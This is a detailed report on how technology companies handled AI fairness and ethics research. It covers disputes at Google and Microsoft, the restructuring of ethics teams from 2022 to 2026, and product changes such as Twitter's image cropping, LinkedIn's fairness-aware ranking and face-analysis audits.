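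The paper's role in Gebru's departure is less clear. She had challenged managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. One told Simonite that people avoided certain technical topics because they feared being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Gebru said that one such argument, in the summer of 2020, had been heated but productive. Google said managers withheld details of the review partly because they feared she would circulate them. Other employees suspected that the paper had come too close to Google's search and advertising businesses, or that rival responsible AI teams resented it. Nobody has established who decided to stop the paper. The episode is good evidence that Google would block a critical paper, but weaker evidence that it would dismiss someone just for writing one.

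### Was the paper good enough to publish?

Dean defended the order by saying that Google required two weeks to review a paper but had received this one a day before the conference deadline, and that someone had approved it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He also said that a group from several departments had then reviewed it and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", in particular because it omitted newer research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias.

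MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had an unusually long list of 128 references. The draft did mention work on shrinking models and measuring their bias, but argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

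The complaint about energy had some merit. The paper cites an estimate that training one language model released 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. That estimate included neural architecture search, in which computers try out many designs for a model. It was more than 400 times the same earlier study's estimate for a single training run of BERT, which was 1,438 pounds, or less than 1 ton. The published paper does mention the smaller figure, as the equivalent of a flight across America. But developers usually train a model many times, so the estimate for a single run understates the total.

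Dean's point about bias also has some support in the published version. Bender and colleagues explain at length how bias gets into a model, but say little about reducing it in one that already exists. They suggest that further training on carefully chosen text might help, but don't discuss how well such corrections worked.

These are ordinary reasons to ask for revisions. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and one academic who had read the submission called it "middle of the road". Kacholia's alternative of removing the Google employees' names is hard to reconcile with Dean's explanation, because it would not have added the missing references. It makes more sense if Google was mainly concerned about what appeared under its name. A company can reasonably care about that, but Dean had told staff that Google's aim was to match the rigor of peer-reviewed journals.

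The paper appeared in March 2021 with four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell. According to the acknowledgments, it was the work of seven people, some of whom removed their names because their employer required it. Google's order kept the company's name off the paper but did not prevent its publication, and the dispute brought it far more attention than a literature review normally gets. Two months later, Google announced that large language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant.

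### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the argument that Google could police itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell suspected that racism and sexism had played a part. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for her notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents. Google suspended her in January 2021, saying she had triggered an internal security system.

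Google fired Margaret Mitchell, a co-lead of its AI ethics research group, on February 19, 2021. The company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules several times, including by taking confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, described the firing that day as a further blow to a company already facing an uproar over its record on diversity.

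Both explanations could be true. Mitchell may have broken a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against a critic than against others. To judge whether dismissal was proportionate, an outsider would need to know what the documents contained and how Google had treated similar violations. In any case, the alleged discrimination was against employees, so Google was not rejecting a finding about a product when it dismissed her.

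Dean also wrote to staff that month about Gebru's exit. SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits after controversy* quotes him as saying the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". He apologized for how Google had handled her departure but did not say it had been wrong about the paper.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Google began tightening its control over research several months before it objected to Gebru's paper. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes internal web pages where Google told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020. The subjects included bias in Google's own services, face analysis,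 China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation.

The new process added a step to Google's existing checks of papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. According to one of the web pages, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google declined to comment on the report, and the reporters could not determine whether the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had gone through the new process.

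The reporters described three papers that changed after Google staff intervened:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | The draft raised concerns about "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and political polarization, and mentioned YouTube | The paper says such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and mentions no Google products |
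| Software for understanding a foreign language | The draft referred to mistakes by Google Translate | The paper has a softer reference to them |
| Language models that reproduce their training text | The draft said this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The paper leaves out the legal risks |

Only the paper on recommendations clearly concerned bias. A senior manager had told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from "the real challenges". The published wording suggests that they followed the first instruction more closely. The change to the third paper is easier to defend, since a company lawyer could fairly say that computer scientists are not the right people to declare something a breach of copyright. That review still took more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to colleagues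 about lawyers' changes to a paper on language models, possibly the same one. Simonite reports that Carlini compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in" and said it played down the problems the researchers had found.

Mitchell, who was still at Google when Reuters published its report, said that blocking sound research for reasons unrelated to its quality would amount to "a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three altered papers are few by comparison, but they are only the ones the reporters found, and neither count includes studies that researchers decided not to begin because they expected trouble.

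Google executives promised changes to research review at a staff meeting in February 2021, according to a recording that Reuters heard. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. Most papers would not need extra vetting. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the changes mainly eased review for researchers whose topics were neither sensitive nor commercial.

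Companies can also restrict how findings circulate among their own staff. Woo's *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies* reports that employees who study how people use Google's devices were told to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their work or restrict access to the documents. The account comes from one person with direct knowledge of the instruction. If staff only changed the wording, product teams could still use the results, but engineers can't request access to a restricted document if they don't know it exists.

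### Blocking a paper and refusing to change a product

Whether a company lets outsiders read a researcher's findings is a separate decision from whether it fixes the product for users. Suppose a researcher finds that a translation program usually turns a gender-neutral word for "doctor" into "he", recommends a correction and writes a paper. The company could correct the program and block the paper. Its users would benefit, but competitors with the same flaw would learn nothing. Or it could publish the paper and leave the program alone. Users would keep getting biased translations, but journalists, customers and regulators would have evidence to support demands for a change.

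A company may soften a paper about a problem and still fix the problem. Reuters' source described a change in how a paper referred to Google Translate's mistakes, but that change doesn't show whether engineers fixed them. Google has also published many papers on responsible AI, but their number is not a measure of how often its product teams followed the advice in them.

Google's policy required consultation before research started, which went further than editing finished papers. If lawyers discourage a researcher from testing a service for bias, a product team may have no finding to accept or refuse. Facebook's order to stop studying race in account removals had a similar effect, although Google's policy did not forbid the work.

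### Google's reviewers and the Bard chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had released a comparable chatbot. Google's leaders declared a "code red" within weeks. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments" (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold Google's AI principles.

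In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the release of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, made their attempt public in April. The Times also reported an allegation that Gennai had removed the recommendation against release from their risk assessment and played down the risks. Gennai denied weakening the assessment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment.

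Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had overruled her team's assessment. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* relays the explanation that a group of senior leaders took part in the decision and judged it appropriate to proceed with "a limited experimental launch", alongside further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google released a public preview of Bard soon afterward.

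Both investigations reported that reviewers objected and that Google went ahead anyway. Both relied on employees' accounts. Comparing the two versions of the document would easily settle the dispute over whether Gennai played down the risks or added to them. Her procedural argument deserves serious consideration, because if the reviewers' job was only to list risks, removing their recommendation would have left their findings intact. But executives deciding whether to release a product would presumably want to know that the specialists who had examined it opposed the release.

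On Gennai's account, calling Bard an "experiment" limited what the reviewers could recommend, so whoever applied the label also reduced their authority. Google overruled the reviewers, although it added some precautions. Their reported concerns were about accuracy and danger, and none of these accounts describes a test that compared how Bard treated different groups.

One employee had written in an internal message in February that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed. Their agreement shows that doubts about Bard were common among staff, but the message was one employee's opinion, not the result of a review.

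About ten months before the Google reviewers objected, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. These objections concerned society as a whole, and the product team might have had to restrict the chatbot or not release it to address them. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

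### Microsoft, Bing Image Creator and living artists

The ethics and society team at Microsoft helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. In 2022 it examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. The team warned in a memo that the tool could harm artists. According to the memo, quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, testing showed that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works".

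The team wrote that probably few artists had consented to the use of their work as training data. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users "full ownership rights" to the images they made. The team considered it "ethically suspect" to suggest that users owned images that reproduced somebody else's work.

Much of the memo was about the damage to Microsoft. The team warned that artists' complaints and bad publicity were a risk "significant enough to require redress before it damages Microsoft's brand." Ethics staff at other companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that they got more done when they presented an ethical problem as a business risk in this way. The team did not persuade Microsoft to adopt the two remedies that are publicly known.

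One proposal was to stop people from using living artists' names in their prompts. That would have prevented the copying the team had found in its tests, though users could still have described an artist's style without the name. The other was a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work for sale when somebody searched for that artist. This would have been a much larger project, because Microsoft would have needed to sign up artists and handle sales. A product team would understandably not build a marketplace before a launch, but its reason for not blocking the names, at least for the trial, is less clear.

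Employees told Platformer that Microsoft implemented neither proposal before it released the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before the launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. These statements could both be true if Microsoft made other changes. But it did not specify its changes in the reply that Platformer published, so it is impossible to judge whether they made it harder to imitate a living artist.

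The dispute was about consent, ownership and income. The team could also have looked for bias in the tool, for example by counting who appeared in pictures of doctors, but the memo as reported does not cover this. An image generator that showed every group fairly could still have copied a living painter's style. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023, about five months after the tool's first release, so it could not check whether the modifications worked.

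## What became of the teams?

Starting in September 2022, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Twitch and Google closed, split up or moved at least seven teams that worked on fairness or on AI ethics more broadly. The team called META was at Twitter, not at the company Meta, which had teams called Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI.

| When | Team | What happened to the staff | Explanation or circumstances |
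|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24 people, most to get other roles | Similar work to continue in more specialized teams |
| November 2022 | Twitter, META | 16 of 17 laid off | Layoffs across the company |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 people in 2020, then about 7, then none | More of the work to happen inside product teams |
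| Spring 2023 | Twitch, AI ethics | Team closed | Wider job cuts |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most moved to generative AI products | Work to continue in the new groups |
| Early 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | 90 percent moved to trust and safety | Clearer accountability |
| September 2026 | Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | About 90 people moved to global affairs | Responsibility teams to work closer together |

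### The closures of 2022 and 2023

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Meta, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams notice potential harms to society, a much wider job than looking for bias. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded the team (Taylor 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). In the summer of 2022, Meta had announced its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims but did not guarantee every member a new job. Meta expected most members to continue similar work in "more issue-specific teams", according to Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical*.

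Zvika Krieger, who used to lead the team, gave a blunter explanation to Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022) in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*. He said such teams have to show more impact to survive when budgets tighten. He pointed out that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech." If he is right, companies protect the work whose absence users would notice. That puts fairness staff at risk, because a woman who is never shown a job advertisement doesn't know she missed it. But by May 2023 Meta had cut more visible work too, laying off 200 content moderators and more than 100 people who worked on the integrity of its platforms, according to AdExchanger (2023).

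Twitter closed META on the evening of November 3, 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that Twitter had let go of the whole team "minus one" (Gizmodo, 2022). AdExchanger, citing CNBC, reported that the team had 17 people before the layoffs. Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked whether anyone would continue the work, and in its email to employees it mentioned only putting the company "on a healthy path".

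About half of Twitter's 7,500 employees were expecting to lose their jobs, so any team might have suffered badly. But if each of META's 17 members had independently faced a one-in-two chance of dismissal, the chance of losing at least 16 would have been about 1 in 7,300. Twitter must have cut the team as a unit, as it did its human rights team, though the calculation doesn't show why. In remarks published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, META's former director, said that people misread the work of ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. A new owner looking for savings might also have cut a research group with little regard for its subject.

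Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team is the best documented, because Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that began it. In October 2022 John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing him to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen within product teams.

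Most members did get other jobs at Microsoft. The seven or so who stayed struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them that the company was eliminating the team after all. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* dates the closure to January, when Microsoft announced its wider layoffs, and gives the company's figure of fewer than ten staff.

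The team at Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, may have come closest of all these teams to pure fairness work. Women and people of color had long complained about harassment there, and critics said the site's recommendation algorithms made it worse by deciding which streamers to promote. Nelson (2023), in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*, summarizes a Washington Post report that Twitch set up a responsible AI team specifically to examine those algorithms. Former employees said in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) that Twitch closed the team while it was still new. Duffy, writing for CNN in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, says only that Twitch laid off "some employees" who worked on responsible AI and related subjects.

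Meta's Responsible AI team, which built Fairness Flow, lasted longer. In June 2022 Meta handed control of much of its AI work back to its product groups (Meta, 2022). The specialists in recommendations and advertising joined product engineering, but the Responsible AI staff joined a team called Social Impact, separate from the engineers whose models they were supposed to help test. In November 2023, according to press reports, Meta split up the team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

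### Google moves its teams twice

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018, and her handling of the Bard review caused a dispute in 2023. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes the team as experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, and puts fairness first among the commitments they were meant to uphold. In early 2024 Gennai left, and Google moved 90 percent of the team's members to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the changes left employees questioning whether the company could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

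That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He said other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was spending more on testing. The two moves were meant to clarify who was accountable for what.

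In August 2026, by contrast, Google announced that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would join global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy, according to an internal email that the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reviewed. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) places the move in early September, as part of a wider reorganization. Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had announced other changes to the lab on August 5.

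The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Press accounts of the move don't mention bias among the team's tasks, though a team of 90 may well do some work on it.

Staff told managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of Woo's report. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

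Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report, relays more specific assurances from Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team. She said the team would keep its direction, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support publishing the team's results outside the company. The promise about publishing matters at Google in particular because of the company's "sensitive topics" review of 2020.

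The staff worry about both access and independence. People who work in the same lab as the developers hear about changes early and informally, and an official promise of access does not fully replace that. The effect on independence is harder to judge, because the team is moving from one conflict of interest to another. Inside DeepMind, it belonged to the lab whose releases it might delay. In global affairs, it belongs to the division that has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and that may not welcome a published finding that one of them isn't. A policy division could also give a review team authority that it never had in a research lab. At Facebook, the policy staff under Joel Kaplan had enough power to block a misinformation model. The team's authority would then depend heavily on which findings the division chose to back.

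Google's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. It said it moved staff into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, and moved staff out in 2026 to bring them closer to other responsibility teams. Some of the same people may have moved both times. Google could reasonably argue that its needs had changed, since trust and safety had become a bigger center of testing. But something else must also have changed if each arrangement was the best way to influence a model at the time. By giving an assurance about access, King conceded that the team still needs what the first move was meant to provide.

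### Does it help to spread specialists across product teams?

The case for dispersing the teams is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Meta argued in 2022 that central AI teams struggle with "the last mile", because product teams may not manage to turn a central team's work into something they can use. Meta was discussing AI in general, but its argument fits what fairness staff told Ahlawat and colleagues. The staff said that product teams kept release dates secret and that a central team had to look for products to work on.

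Suppose a company spreads 24 specialists evenly over 12 product groups. Each group gets two people who attend its meetings and know its schedule. If those two find that a feature works badly for older users, they can raise it with the right engineer the same afternoon. But nobody has the job of noticing that four other groups have the same problem. A central team of 24 would be more likely to notice the pattern, but would find it harder to reach the right engineer.

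A company can get some of both advantages by dispersing most of its specialists and keeping a central office with power over the rules. Microsoft more or less did this when it closed its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. It already had champions inside its engineering and sales teams. Its experts now receive nearly twice as many generative AI cases a year as in 2024. That growth shows that the review system has survived and expanded, but it is much weaker evidence of the system's quality, since Microsoft also had far more AI products to review.

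Former members of the ethics and society team thought Microsoft had lost the people who helped designers apply the company's rules to its products. One said that designers would read the central office's principles and have no idea how to apply them, and "our job was to show them". The team had also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might cause harm. Product teams could learn to do this work themselves, especially with former members of the team among them. Whether they did depends on what jobs those people were given, which Microsoft did not specify in its statement at the time.

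In the statement, the company said instead that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and central office over the previous six years. This can be true even if the number fell in the final year. It also doesn't distinguish a full-time specialist from an engineer with one extra duty. A Google spokesperson similarly told Fortune (2023) that the company was "continuing to invest in these teams", and called the Financial Times' claims about cuts inaccurate.

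Montgomery's own words are the strongest reason for doubt. He first attributed the October transfers to pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly, and mentioned strengthening product teams only when staff asked whether their team was finished. Five months later, the remaining central team was gone. The reorganization could still have improved the ethics work, but the company would need to show that it had. It could compare how many products were tested for fairness before and after the change, how many of those tests found a gap, and how often the product team closed it.

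### Staff, independence and remit

When a company closes a fairness team, it can lose the team's staff, end the team's independence or stop its work. Journalists often treat these as the same loss.

AI ethics layoffs at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter numbered in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs at large technology companies, according to Information Age, which cites the Financial Times. But the teams were small, so a few dozen layoffs could remove most of a company's experience in the field, as happened at Twitter. Google's transfers were not staff cuts, according to King. When Google told Bloomberg in 2021 that it had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", it was counting far more than the dozen or so on its Ethical AI team. A company can therefore close a well-known team without changing its published total much.

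A team's independence mostly has to be inferred from who reports to whom. The 2026 transfer at Google is the clearest case, because employees raised the issue before the move. They feared a loss of independence, but evidence to confirm it, such as a test the division delayed or a paper it stopped, could take years to come out. The closures at Twitter and Microsoft removed independent voices more directly. The employee who asked Montgomery to reconsider spoke as a member of a team that had "always been deeply concerned" with effects on society. The same objection from one person in a product group would have been easier to dismiss.

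Twitch and Twitter are the clearest cases of a company losing fairness work. Twitch had assigned its team to examine recommendation algorithms after complaints of bias. Twitter's team audited algorithms for unintended harms and biases, and its work on image cropping had led the company to drop a feature. On the day of the layoffs, Joan Deitchman, a former engineering manager on the team, listed its other work, including studies of which posts the algorithms amplified and new tools for building ethical AI. "All that is gone," she wrote. At Meta and Microsoft, other groups may have continued the fairness work. Meta's Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft's ethics and society team also had such broad remits that their closure is weak evidence about fairness work specifically.

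### Burnout and careers

Margaret Mitchell told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that she had burned out after about two years at Google and taken medical leave. Like most public accounts, hers comes from someone who left after a conflict, and people with quieter careers in the field have less reason to talk to a journalist. The interview study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues covers more ordinary experience. Its participants described fairness work that they did in their spare time and their employers hardly noticed. Working this way could plausibly lead to exhaustion and missed promotions, but the researchers did not measure either.

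Reorganizations also strain these teams, because a specialist's influence depends on knowing the right engineers and having a manager who will defend the work. Samy Bengio, whom Google's Ethical AI researchers regarded as a key ally, resigned in April 2021, a few months after Gebru's departure, and other researchers told Bloomberg they were interviewing elsewhere. The DeepMind staff who asked to stay with research groups in 2026 had a similar problem, because a researcher who moves to a policy division may find it harder to return to a research job, whatever Google promises about publishing.

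When Twitter laid her off, Lum wrote that she felt relief "because it's all over", along with pride and sadness about what the team could still have done. Her former director, Chowdhury, took a fellowship in responsible AI at Harvard. Well-known researchers like these can find jobs at universities and nonprofits, where they may criticize companies more freely but lose access to company data. Less is known about the designers and engineers on the same teams, who may have returned to ordinary product work.

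### Has work on security and catastrophic risk displaced fairness?

The need for experts on weapons or cyberattacks can't explain the first closures. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team and Twitter closed its machine learning ethics team, META, before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and both companies were cutting costs. At Microsoft, the stated pressure was to release products faster. Nobody in the recorded meeting is reported to have said that the company needed the team's positions for weapons or cyberattack experts.

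The case that safety work displaced fairness work is stronger after that. Google's Responsible Innovation team included specialists in racial justice, and its official description put fairness first. Two years after most of that team moved, Google's best-known responsibility team was one that tested for weapons risks. In a note in April 2024, Pichai asked for "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" products and more attempts to break them before release, but he did not mention fairness or bias in the section on responsibility. He wrote the note about two months after Gemini's pictures of historical figures embarrassed the company, which may be why he put accuracy first. Google also reportedly gave instructions to remove language about diversity from some studies of its devices' users. This suggests that some topics had also become politically awkward, which is a separate cause from competition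 with safety work.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the teams have different responsibilities. A company can add 50 people to test for biological weapons and still keep all its fairness specialists. The two jobs need different skills, so a biosecurity expert rarely replaces a fairness researcher directly. But the teams do compete for money, computing time and, above all, executives' attention before a launch. The recent reports from Microsoft and Google give more space to security, child safety and dangerous content than to bias.

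Some evidence suggests that fairness work has continued. The review of 161 studies by Deng, Balayn and colleagues found specialized responsible AI jobs and established procedures more often in research from 2023 onward than in earlier research. Microsoft was still publishing comparisons of speech recognition across genders and ages in 2025. Google's totals for its papers on responsible AI and on AI risk use different categories, so they cannot show whether work on bias rose or fell. Public attention and company reporting have probably shifted from fairness toward safety, but showing that companies moved jobs from one to the other would require a yearly count of the people whose main work is measuring how products treat different groups.

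## When have fairness findings changed a product?

In 2021, Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop most of the photos in its feed, after employees found that it favored some groups over others. By then LinkedIn had changed its search tool for recruiters, and several companies had improved their face-analysis software. Meta later changed how it delivers housing advertisements. In each case somebody had measured a gap between groups, but that was rarely the company's only reason for acting.

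### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter showed photo previews in a fixed shape, so it cropped many of them. Its cropping model scored each part of a photo by how likely people were to look at it, a measure called saliency, and centered the preview on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted pictures containing a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, and complained that the preview showed the light-skinned one. Others complained that the model cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. Twitter replied that it had tested the model before releasing it and found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

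A few striking examples can't establish that a system is biased. One user ran a fairer experiment with 92 comparisons of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces, but a sample that small could easily miss a preference of a few percentage points. Even if the software had no preference, chance alone could have given either group about 40 to 60 percent of the previews.

For *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), three Twitter researchers paired photos of people from different groups and recorded which person the cropping software picked. Unbiased software would pick each group half the time. Twitter's public summary reported a departure from equal treatment of 8 percent in favor of women over men and 4 percent in favor of white people over Black people. The departure was 7 percent between white and Black women, and 2 percent between white and Black men. In about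 three of every 100 photos of either gender, the software centered on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports jersey, but the researchers did not find that it focused on women's bodies.

Yee and colleagues also explain how a small difference in scores can have a large effect. If the model gives one face a score of 0.81 and the other 0.80, the software shows only the first. If it scores one group slightly higher in most photos, that group will get most of the previews.

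The researchers recommended that Twitter get rid of saliency-based cropping instead of trying to retrain the model until the percentages were equal. Equal percentages would not have dealt with another complaint, because people would still have had no say in how a picture of them appeared. The researchers argued that fairness metrics alone could not capture this kind of harm.

In October 2020, Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and its head of design, Dantley Davis, had already publicly promised to rely less on automatic cropping. Twitter began testing full-size previews in March 2021 and released them on phones in early May, about two weeks before it published the study. The researchers supplied evidence for a change that two executives already supported. It is less clear whether the same evidence would have persuaded executives who wanted to keep the feature.

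### LinkedIn's search for recruiters

LinkedIn sells a search tool that shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates. If the ranking model has learned from biased data, women may make up half of the qualified candidates but a much smaller share of those on the first page. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn measured this gap and reordered the results.

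They compare a group's share of the top *k* results with a desired share, which can be its share of all the qualified candidates:

Skew@k = ln(share of the top k results / desired share)

A skew of zero means a group's share of the top results equals its share of the qualified candidates, and a negative skew means the group appears too rarely. In the paper's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search, but the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. Men make up 40 percent of the qualified candidates and 20 percent of the top results, so their skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69.

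LinkedIn re-ranked candidates after the model had scored them, without changing the scores. The simplest method Geyik and colleagues describe fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum, which is the group's desired share multiplied by the position and rounded down. If so, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is the same product rounded up.

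Suppose 60 percent of the qualified candidates are women, but the model gives its five highest scores to men. The original list would start with five men. Under the new method a man still comes first, but a woman must come second, because 60 percent of two places, rounded down, is one. A man takes third place, and women take fourth and fifth. Recruiters who look at only five people now see three women and two men.

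LinkedIn tested the change on live searches, showing one group of recruiters the original ranking and another the new one. The share of searches with representative results rose from about a third to 95 percent. Business metrics did not change by a statistically significant amount, and LinkedIn released the new ranking to all users of the tool worldwide.

It makes sense that re-ranking does little harm in a large search. The top 100 candidates out of 80,000 are the best-scoring eighth of one percent, so the next woman or man down the list may be almost as good a match. In a search with only 12 qualified people, re-ranking might move a much weaker candidate up. A representative list also reproduces any imbalance in the pool it starts from. If women make up 15 percent of the engineers who meet a recruiter's requirements, the method aims for a list that is 15 percent women, whatever kept other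 women out of the pool. The reported results don't cover whether more women got jobs.

### Face analysis after a public audit

In the *Gender Shades* study, outside researchers named three companies whose software often misclassified darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, and added two companies that the first study had not named. All three of the original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. These were the error rates:

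| Program | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The new versions were more accurate overall, so these companies did not have to give up accuracy to make their products fairer. They also had a commercial reason to act, because customers could now compare them by name.

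The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that being named helped prompt the other companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as fast as the named companies from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of portrait the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to it, in which case it would have improved less on other photos. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing a person's gender was a different task from identifying a person.

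Some of the companies' own staff may have raised the problem earlier. If so, the public audit gave them a deadline, which internal reports usually lack, because outsiders were going to publish regardless.

### How Meta changed the delivery of housing ads

The fullest record of a fairness change concerns Meta, because the US government sued the company. Nearly six years before the suit, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing marketers exclude African Americans from seeing some ads. A federal housing official filed a complaint in August 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The government sued in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day.

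The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three main allegations. The first is that Meta let advertisers use characteristics such as race, religion and disability to decide who could see a housing ad. The second is that Meta's Special Ad Audience tool, which looked for people similar to those an advertiser had selected, took race and sex into account. The third is that Meta's delivery algorithms used such characteristics to predict who would find an ad relevant, even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. These remained allegations because the case ended without a trial.

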